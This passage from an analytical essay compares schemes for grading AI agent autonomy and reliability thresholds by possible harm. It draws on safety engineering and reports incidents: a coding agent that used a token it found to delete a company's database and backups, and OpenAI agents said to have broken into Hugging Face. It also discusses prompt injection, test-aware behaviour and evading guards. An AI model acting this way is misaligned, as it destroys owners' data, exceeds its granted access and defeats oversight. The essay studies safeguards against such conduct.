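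The checks depend on a score for possible consequences:

score = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is how many systems the change affects, P is how much extra privilege it needs, D is how sensitive the data is, I is how hard the change is to undo, and U is how uncertain the evidence is. The Greek letters are weights. The company's policy and any legal restrictions then help convert the score into a level.

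| Level | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Diagnostic query | Read only |
| L1 | Restarting a batch of servers | A person submits the change |
| L2 | Restarting one server that stores no data | Automatic policy check |
| L3 | Adding capacity or undoing a software release | Review by several automated validators |
| L4 | Changing a firewall or exporting logs | Automated review and human signatures |
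| L5 | Deleting audit logs | The agent may not do it |

He and Yu call these autonomy levels, but their scale runs in almost the opposite direction to that of Feng and colleagues. L5 is a forbidden action on He and Yu's scale and an agent that nobody can steer on Feng's.

He and Yu follow one firewall change through the system. An agent investigating slow service proposes a rule that would let traffic reach a group of servers through port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. The software converts the request into a structured proposal that lists the servers, the port and the way to undo the change (deleting the rule). It attaches the evidence, including measurements of the delay and an incident ticket.

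The proposal scores 8.5, which puts it at L4. Several automated validators review it, and the one responsible for security can veto it alone. Human operators then sign that specific proposal together with its evidence, so nobody can reuse their approval for another change. The system issues a time-limited certificate. Before acting, the broker checks the certificate again and confirms the servers' settings have not changed too much since the approval. If the agent had asked to open port 22, used for remote control of a server, to the whole internet, the security validator would have vetoed it.

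The score of 8.5 is hard to interpret because He and Yu do not publish the weights, the five component scores or the boundaries between levels. They want security engineers to set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgements, favouring stricter checks when the evidence is uncertain. The table uses invented component scores, from 0 to 10, to show how much the overall score depends on the weights.

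| | Firewall rule | Deleting the only copy of a small dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 10 | 1 |
| Privilege | 9 | 2 |
| Data sensitivity | 9 | 3 |
| Irreversibility | 2 | 10 |
| Uncertainty | 7 | 1 |
| Score with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Score with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

The firewall rule looks far more serious than the deletion when reach has the largest weight, but less serious when irreversibility does. Because the components are added together, low scores on some of them can offset a permanent loss. He and Yu partly guard against this by letting a company set a minimum requirement for a whole class of actions, regardless of the score. Their example of something an agent should never do on its own is deleting a database.

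They tested a prototype on one workstation with simulated target systems. Three engineers labelled 500 proposals beforehand, and the prototype ran through them in five rounds, for 2,500 attempts. The scorer chose the same checks as the engineers 96.8% of the time, and the system handled 68.2% of actions without the human approval they would otherwise have needed. It wrongly let through unsafe changes at a rate of 0.4%.

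If that rate refers to all attempts, it means ten unsafe admissions, or an average of two in each round of 500. He and Yu do not report how many of the proposals were unsafe. If 250 in each round were, the system let through about 1 unsafe change in 125, but if only 50 were, it let through 1 in 25. A safety engineer would want to know the share of unsafe changes let through, because it corresponds to a probability of failure on demand. The 0.4% also does not distinguish minor breaches from serious ones.

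The design has limits that better scoring would not remove. Each score covers one proposal, and He and Yu acknowledge that a series of individually reasonable changes can add up to a dangerous one. Their system can suspend a whole type of action and reconstruct past decisions, but someone has to notice the pattern. The design also assumes that the company's systems accept changes only from the broker. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a broker at OpenAI would not have controlled Hugging Face's systems.

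### Sorting whole agents into risk tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides an online questionnaire that a company with hundreds of agents could use to decide quickly which ones deserve attention. The person filling it in chooses one of Feng's five levels and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the number of people it could affect, the sensitivity of its data and whether its actions are reversible.

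An agent is in the high-risk tier if any of its scores is 3 or its autonomy level is L5, in the medium tier if its highest score is 2, and in the low tier if every score is 1. Low-risk agents need documentation and basic human oversight. Medium-risk agents also need controls such as an off switch. High-risk agents need measures such as independent validation and may require approval from the company's board.

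Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that several low scores could not hide a high one, as they can in a weighted sum. In their example, a decision-support tool averages only 1.42 but lands in the high tier because it scores 3 for sensitive data. They also include the average in the rules, saying that it helps to separate low from medium risk, but it can never change the result. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier.

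The drawback is that the tiers separate agents poorly. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of the twelve scores, one gives the low tier, 4,095 give the medium tier and the rest, over 99%, give the high tier. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the seven example agents is in the low tier. Even a simple assistant that answers questions from company documents is medium risk, because it remembers the current session and can see internal data. A surgical robot and a tool that summarises medical records for a doctor could both be high risk and face the same set of controls.

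Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that the rule is too strict and might discourage useful products. They argue that finding serious risks early lets developers add protection before a product is widely used. This is a good reason to examine an agent, but it does not help a company decide how much more reliable the robot should be than the summarising tool.

The scores also depend on who gives them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They give a transaction agent that can make purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. Under their definitions, full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, which would move the agent from the medium tier to the high tier. They do say that medium is arguably the lowest tier any customer-facing transaction agent should have, and that added features could easily raise it. Still, one mistaken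 score can remove a requirement, much as a wrong severity class can for an aircraft.

All seven examples are illustrations, not assessments of particular products. The questionnaire is available to use, but Liu and colleagues provide no data on whether agents in the high tier cause more harm than others.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses a similar highest-score rule to decide who may use a model. It would assign each AI system to one of three tiers according to its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. Students could freely download a simple model for learning, while only vetted organisations could use the most powerful models, through monitored access. A system for operating critical infrastructure would be in the strictest tier even if its capability were modest. Toh and Jain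 want an independent body to define the tiers. Their scheme sets no reliability requirement for the work a model does.

### Reliability that rises with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues come closest to asking for a stricter success rate. They measure how reliable agents are and recommend that the required reliability rise with an agent's autonomy. A coding assistant can be useful despite frequent errors because a programmer reviews its work, whereas the same errors by an unattended customer-service agent reach the customer. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone.

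The size of the increase depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 9 of every 10 errors, 1 task in 100 still goes wrong with this agent, so it would have to succeed on 99% of tasks to do as well alone. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, 1 task in 20 goes wrong, and an agent working alone would need to succeed on 95% of tasks to match that. Rabanser and colleagues do not set such figures.

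Their recommendation also concerns autonomy more than harm. An agent that tags holiday photographs may have no human reviewer, for example, but its errors do little harm. They also suggest stricter safety requirements for coding agents that could take destructive actions, and minimum scores that an agent must reach before a company moves it from a trial into regular use. They leave the company to choose the thresholds.

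### The schemes compared

EASA's scheme has the strongest record in practice because certification projects already use part of it. He and Yu have tested a prototype in simulation, and Liu and colleagues have released a working questionnaire. The other schemes for agents are still proposals, though Rabanser and colleagues have data for the metrics their scheme would use.

| Scheme | What it grades | Who judges the possible harm | What becomes stricter | Failure rate | Use so far |
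|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | An AI system in a particular aviation use | The applicant, with review by the regulator | Evidence, as risk and reliance rise | No separate rate for AI | Some certification projects; the general rules are proposals |
| Feng and colleagues | How far an agent works without its user | No formal step; the developer chooses the level | User involvement, as advice for high-stakes work | None; required success rate left open | Proposal; ARC uses the five levels |
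| Hsu and colleagues | One installed agent | The bank, or a regulator that sets requirements | Testing and its independence | None; the bank sets the floors | Working draft |
| He and Yu | One proposed action | An automated scorer that engineers have tuned | Automated checks, then human approval, then a ban | None; only a consequence score | Prototype with simulated systems |
| Liu and colleagues | An agent as a whole | The person who fills in the questionnaire | Controls, up to independent validation | None; scores from 1 to 3 | Online tool with illustrative examples |
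| Toh and Jain | Who may use a model | An independent body, in their preferred version | Restrictions on access | None | Proposal |
| Rabanser and colleagues | An agent's measured reliability | A language model rates rule-breaking in tests | Required reliability, as autonomy rises | None; the company sets thresholds | Metrics tested on 15 models; governance rules only recommended |

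## Should AI autonomy thresholds rise with possible harm?

For decades, engineers have set stricter limits on failure where it would cause more harm, but some differences between AI agents and valves affect whether this practice can work for agents.

### What the older industries share

Engineers working on process plants, airliners, the Sizewell B reactor and driverless cars decide how bad a failure would be before they decide how often it may happen. They require worse failures to be rarer. Each higher SIL lowers the allowed failure rate by a factor of 10, and each step from major to hazardous to catastrophic in an aircraft lowers it by a factor of 100. Because a single device rarely meets the strictest rates, engineers add safeguards that fail for different reasons. Where nobody can measure the rate, as with flight-control software, regulators ask for more rigorous development instead.

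The first of these steps has caused the most trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) wrote in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident to a modern aircraft has happened because engineers failed to build a system to its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as with MCAS. If the same pattern holds for agents, a firm is more likely to go wrong by overlooking or underrating a harm than by miscounting its agent's errors.

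Rigorous development carries over least well to AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that the methods standards prescribe for each SIL depend on engineers being able to determine what a system will do by how they design and build it. Developers cannot do that for a trained model, so they have to rely more on independent safeguards.

### Where they differ

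| Case | Unit | Who bears the harm | Status of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Failures per demand or per hour | Workers and neighbours | The company chooses the tolerable frequency, within any limits the regulator sets |
| Airliners | Failures per flight hour | Passengers and crew | FAA guidance, which a manufacturer may depart from |
| Sizewell B | Failures per demand | Workers and the public | Part of a safety case that inspectors had to accept |
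| Automated driving in the EU | Deaths per hour of operation | Passengers and other road users | A suggestion in a footnote |
| AI agents | Usually failures per task | The user, the user's customers and outsiders | No agreed number |

The unit of a reliability target matters because some firms give their agents far more work than others. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks fails about once a year in a small office that gives it 10,000 tasks a year, and about 100 times a day in a company that gives it a million tasks a day.

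Who should set an autonomy threshold depends on who would bear the harm. A firm can decide how much risk to take with its own records, but if it stores bookings for other businesses, it would be risking their records too, and they have had no say. Bloomfield and Rushby call the choice of a tolerable risk social and political, because it depends on who carries the risk and who benefits. They add that people's tolerance varies with the technology, and report one judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. Customers may therefore forgive fewer mistakes from an AI agent than from a clerk.

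Few of the numbers in the table are absolute requirements, but they still have an effect because a manufacturer or plant owner has to defend its own figure to an inspector. Most firms that use AI agents have no inspector, so the same managers would choose the threshold and judge whether the agent met it.

### A database and a refund

Suppose a firm uses one agent to change records in its customer database and to issue refunds, and the agent does 10,000 of each a year. The firm can tolerate losing the database once in 100 years. The agent makes a million changes in that time, so no more than 1 change in a million may destroy the database. If a safeguard can undo the damage, the agent may fail more often:

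allowed failure probability = tolerable losses per year ÷ (actions per year × probability that the safeguard fails)

With a backup that fails 1 time in 100, the agent can be allowed to destroy the database once a year, or once in 10,000 changes. The refunds need no such precaution. If the firm tolerates 100 wrong refunds a year, an error rate of 1 in 100 is acceptable.

| Failure | Tolerated | Allowed failure probability | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
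|---|---|---|---|
| Database lost, no backup | Once in 100 years | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Database lost, backup fails 1 time in 100 | Once in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong refund | 100 times a year | 1 in 100 | 300 |

These tolerances would be consistent with each other if a lost database cost £1 million and a wrong refund cost £100 on average, because each kind of failure would then cost the firm about £10,000 a year. Without a backup, database losses would have to be 10,000 times rarer than wrong refunds because each one would cost 10,000 times as much.

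A single threshold would suit one of the two jobs badly. If the firm required 99% success for both, the agent could wipe the database 100 times a year, and the backup would fail about one of those times. If the firm required 99.99% for both, it would have to run 30,000 refund trials to avoid mistakes costing at most £9,900 a year.

Testing to 1 in 10,000 is practical here. The firm can give the agent realistic changes to make on a copy of the database, and a program can compare the copy before and after. If each trial takes a minute and 20 run at once, 30,000 trials take 25 hours. The 3 million trials needed without a backup would take about 104 days. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the confidence required should also rise with the possible harm. At 99% confidence, the firm would need about 46,000 trials with a backup instead of 30,000.

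### When the backup goes with the database

The backup relaxes the threshold a hundredfold only if it fails independently of the agent. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command removed the database and the backups stored with it, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, explained that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine. Railway later recovered the data.

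For that command, the backup's chance of failing was close to 1, not 1 in 100. In the worked example, that would return the allowed failure probability to 1 in a million. Even a partial link lowers the allowed probability. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the agent's destructive commands also reaches the backup, which otherwise fails 1 time in 100. The backup then fails about 6 times in 100, so the agent is allowed to destroy the database only once in 59,500 changes, and the test grows to nearly 180,000 trials.

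A firm can restore the independence by keeping the backup in a separate account whose password the agent cannot access. It can then test the backup separately, and 300 successful restorations would support the figure of 1 in 100. The calculation is less certain with several safeguards. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a paper proposing how to certify agents, warns that researchers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them.

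### One threshold for every model

Supporters of a fixed threshold want to compare models. METR can put GPT-5 and a model from two years later on the same chart because it uses a 50% success threshold for both. If METR weighted failures by harm, a change in the weighting would look like a change in the models' abilities. The developer of a general-purpose model also does not know who will use it or how much harm its errors will cause.

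Severity ratings are a weak basis for such comparisons. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by the scope of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting and whether someone would notice in time. The paper calls the ratings its authors' illustrative judgements, and no data have validated them. Two evaluators could rate the same failure differently, but they would probably agree on whether a program ran.

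Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that benchmarks are useful for comparing models but that their scores do not establish how a model will perform in service. Zhao compares a benchmark of hard tasks to driving practice, where the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving exam. A learner who stalls on half of the hardest hill starts may still drive safely to work, so the stall rate is a poor basis for estimating the number of accidents.

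Zhao illustrates an acceptance test with an invented example of a language model that answers billing questions. The company accepts the model only if the chance of a serious failure per conversation, such as wrong billing advice or a leak of private data, is below 2.5% at 95% confidence. A test puts the chance at 1.8%, but the upper end of its confidence range is 2.9%, so the company does not accept the model. About 12 serious failures in 667 conversations would give those figures. With 27 in 1,500, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the upper end would fall just below 2.5% and the model would pass. A harm-based threshold therefore does not require a perfect record, though a tester needs more data when the true rate is close to the threshold.

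Evaluators could keep results somewhat comparable by using a few standard failure rates, much as the IEC did with its four SILs. They might report whether an agent fails fewer than 1 time in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 on each type of action. Firms could then compare models on refunds or database changes, and each would choose the band that its own losses require. This would cost far more than producing a single benchmark score, and the 50% threshold would remain the cheaper way to track progress.

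### Rules without numbers

Some researchers would rather control what an agent may do than estimate how often it fails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) limits the automation of each action according to five properties:

- how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong
- whether someone could undo it, and how quickly
- how the time available for a decision compares with the time a competent person needs to review it
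- whether someone can check the result by a means independent of the model
- whether an attacker could influence what the agent sees.

The paper treats reversibility as the most important factor, because a mistake that someone can undo costs money but does no lasting damage. Time matters because a person who needs ten minutes to review an action cannot approve one that must happen within a minute.

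*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, similarly proposes that operators should allow an agent more autonomy only if they also strengthen the limits on its tools, the checks before a change and the means of reversing it. The paper describes this rule as qualitative and not based on measurements.

Rules of this kind can give stronger assurance than a test. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of the unfounded fear that a civil reactor might explode like a nuclear bomb. An engineer can answer that the core does not contain enough fissile material, which is far more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. In the same way, a firm that gives its agent no means of deleting the database does not have to estimate how often the agent would delete it. The PocketOS agent, which used a token it was never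 meant to have, shows how such a rule can fail.

After that incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the company would hold data deleted by a program for 48 hours before erasing it, as it already did for deletions made by hand. Railway gave no failure rate, and the change was clearly worth making without one. Whether 48 hours is enough depends on how quickly the owner notices. If an agent deletes a little-used store of data at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data has been erased.

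A rule alone therefore does not show whether a safeguard is strong enough, and a firm that follows every rule may still lose data too often. Rules can also be too strict. A ban on irreversible actions would stop an agent from sending an email. Even the list in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* needs a number in one place. If a checker is itself a trained model, its measured independence from the agent must be "acceptably close to one".

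The two approaches work better together. When the allowed failure probability is too low to test, as it is for a database without a backup, the firm can change the design until the remaining requirement is testable. The firm can also use the tolerable loss to decide how good a safeguard has to be if a rule doesn't specify it.

### Whether anyone can list the harms

The possible harms from a general-purpose agent are harder to list than those from a pressure vessel, because the agent may book a flight and edit the payroll on the same day. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty for foundation models, which companies adapt to many uses. They argue that the developer cannot carry out the hazard analysis because it does not know where the model will be used, so the company that builds the application has to do it.

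In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a humanoid robot that works in a factory or a retirement home. The same robot can pose different dangers and need different precautions in each place. They recommend that engineers define the setting first and then identify hazards one scenario at a time, because a complex setting has too many hazards to find in a single pass.

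Records of past incidents can give a firm a checklist of possible harms. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 documented incidents with agents in real use. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of incidents with coding agents, found that catastrophic failures were associated with permission to change the surrounding systems. It also counted 48 incidents of financial loss, mostly because agents ordered more computing capacity than they needed. A firm could not calculate failure rates from such records, because they leave out successful tasks and unreported harms.

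The firm can also set an upper limit on the harm without predicting how it would happen. Nuclear engineers design against the largest credible tsunami instead of listing every possible wave. A firm could likewise assume that its agent will do the worst thing its access allows. An agent that can make 200 payments a day of up to £500 each can lose at most £100,000 in a day.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could draw up an adequate set of worst cases for every AI application, because the events can vary so much. Setting the limit also requires knowing what the agent can reach, and PocketOS did not know this. McDermid and colleagues therefore have engineers plan for a system that leaves its intended setting. The objection still holds for an agent with open-ended access to the web and its owner's accounts. Nobody can classify the harm it might do or set its threshold, so under a harm-based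 scheme its owner would have to narrow its access or supervise it. People who value such agents for the wide range of tasks they can do will find that too strict.

### Failures that every copy shares

An agent's failures are mostly systematic, but it can still have a failure rate, as ordinary software can. The bigger problem is that every customer's copy has the same weakness.

Suppose 10,000 firms use the agent from the worked example, and each tolerates losing its database once in 100 years. Together they would lose about 100 databases a year, or two a week. The average would be the same if no firm lost a database for ten years and a faulty update then destroyed 1,000 in one week. Each firm would have faced the risk it accepted, but the companies that recover lost data could not handle 1,000 emergencies at once. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn that minor risks may become intolerable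 when AI repeats them on a vast scale. They recall the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world.

Thresholds chosen by individual firms cannot limit how many firms fail together, just as HSE's limit on the risk to one person does not control the risk to a crowd. The developer or a regulator would have to do that, and one way is to release updates in stages. If the developer sends the faulty update to 1% of the firms first and it destroys 1 database in 10 within a week, 10 firms lose their data instead of 1,000.

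Agents that work together may also spread errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions the case of several agents built on the same model, but notes that evidence of such failures in real use is still limited.

### Failures that someone provokes or the agent intends

A failure rate describes what happens when nobody is trying to cause a failure. Suppose 1 web page in a million contains wording that makes the agent delete the database. A test on 30,000 ordinary pages would have a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker who discovered the wording could use it against every firm that runs the agent. Zhao excludes such attacks from the reliability claim, because attackers adapt to the defences and need not follow any measured pattern of use. A firm needs a separate security argument based on the worst case.

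An agent may also pursue a harmful course of action on its own, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did, rather than make a slip such as misplacing a decimal point. If an agent could tell a test from real work and behaved well only in the test, 30,000 successful trials would provide no evidence of how it would behave in real work.

In both cases, the firm can stop relying on the agent's failure rate and require more of its safeguards. It can treat a hijacking as the event that starts an accident, as an engineer treats rising pressure in a vessel. If the firm expects one hijacking a year and tolerates one lost database in 100 years, the safeguards can fail at most 1 time in 100. If it expects 20 a year, they can fail at most 1 time in 2,000.

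Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, a separate component that checks the main system's behaviour as it runs. This suits tasks in which an answer is easier to check than to produce. In the company and national AI frameworks they examined in 2024, they found only weak forms of testing and adjustments to the model itself. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, describes a related design in which a conventional system runs in parallel and takes over when the risk rises. Engineers can then evaluate the AI in less detail, because safety depends mainly on the conventional system.

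A guard's measured failure rate is reliable only for the kinds of demand it was tested on. An attacker, or an agent looking for a way around the guard, will seek out the cases the guard handles worst. Numerical thresholds therefore cover accidents much better than hostile acts. Classifying the harm still helps with both, because it shows which permissions to withhold and where a guard is worthwhile.

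### The same model with different users

Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If a user asked four questions of the first kind for every one of the second, about 84% of the answers would be correct. For another user with the reverse proportions, about 62% would be correct. With a threshold of 80%, the model would pass for the first user and fail for the second.

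The mix of tasks matters more when the harm is severe, because a small group of tasks may cause almost all of it. Suppose the database agent destroys the database once in a million routine changes but once in 1,000 changes that restructure the tables. At a firm where 1% of changes are restructurings, the overall rate of destruction is about 1 in 91,000, well within the limit of 1 in 10,000. At a firm where 20% of changes are restructurings, it is about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit.

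The way a request is written can also affect accuracy. In an experiment by Sclar and colleagues that Zhao describes, the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points across different formats of requests with the same meaning.

The SIL that a valve can support also depends on how often the plant tests it, but that doesn't make SILs useless. Zhao recommends reporting the number together with the users, the kind of failure, the unit, the version of the service and the conditions for a new assessment. The assessor can also test failure-prone tasks more often than they arise in use and then correct for the difference.

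Withdrawing permissions can make the test much shorter. Suppose each firm withdraws the permissions that would let a routine change destroy the database, so that only restructurings can. The first firm has 100 restructurings a year, and with its backup it can allow 1 in 100 to fail, which takes 300 failure-free trials to test instead of 30,000. The second firm has 2,000 restructurings a year, so it can allow only 1 in 2,000 to fail, which takes 6,000 trials.

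A firm that has just started to use an agent may not know the agent's mix of tasks, and staff will probably hand over harder work as they come to trust it. Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible mixes, and accepts that the evidence may not support any claim. Nobody has yet validated Zhao's method as a whole. Zhao wrote it for services that answer questions, and applying it to agents would require further work because an agent's earlier actions can change the risk of later ones.

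### A model without a single level

If the threshold depends on the harm, the firm in the example would let its agent issue refunds without approval but might require approval before it restructures a table. The model would have no single autonomy level, so a developer could not advertise one and a regulator could not write a rule for all models above a certain level.

Aviation has long worked without such a label for software. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Like Feng and colleagues, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats autonomy as something people grant a system, not as a measure of how well the system performs.

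Buyers and regulators would lose a quick way to sort hundreds of products. A developer could meet part of that need by publishing failure rates for each type of action, along with the task mix and version it tested. A firm could then apply its own task mix and tolerable losses, much as a plant engineer combines a valve's published failure rate with the plant's test interval. Small firms that cannot run even 300 trials would depend on these figures, although the developer would have measured them on other organizations' databases.
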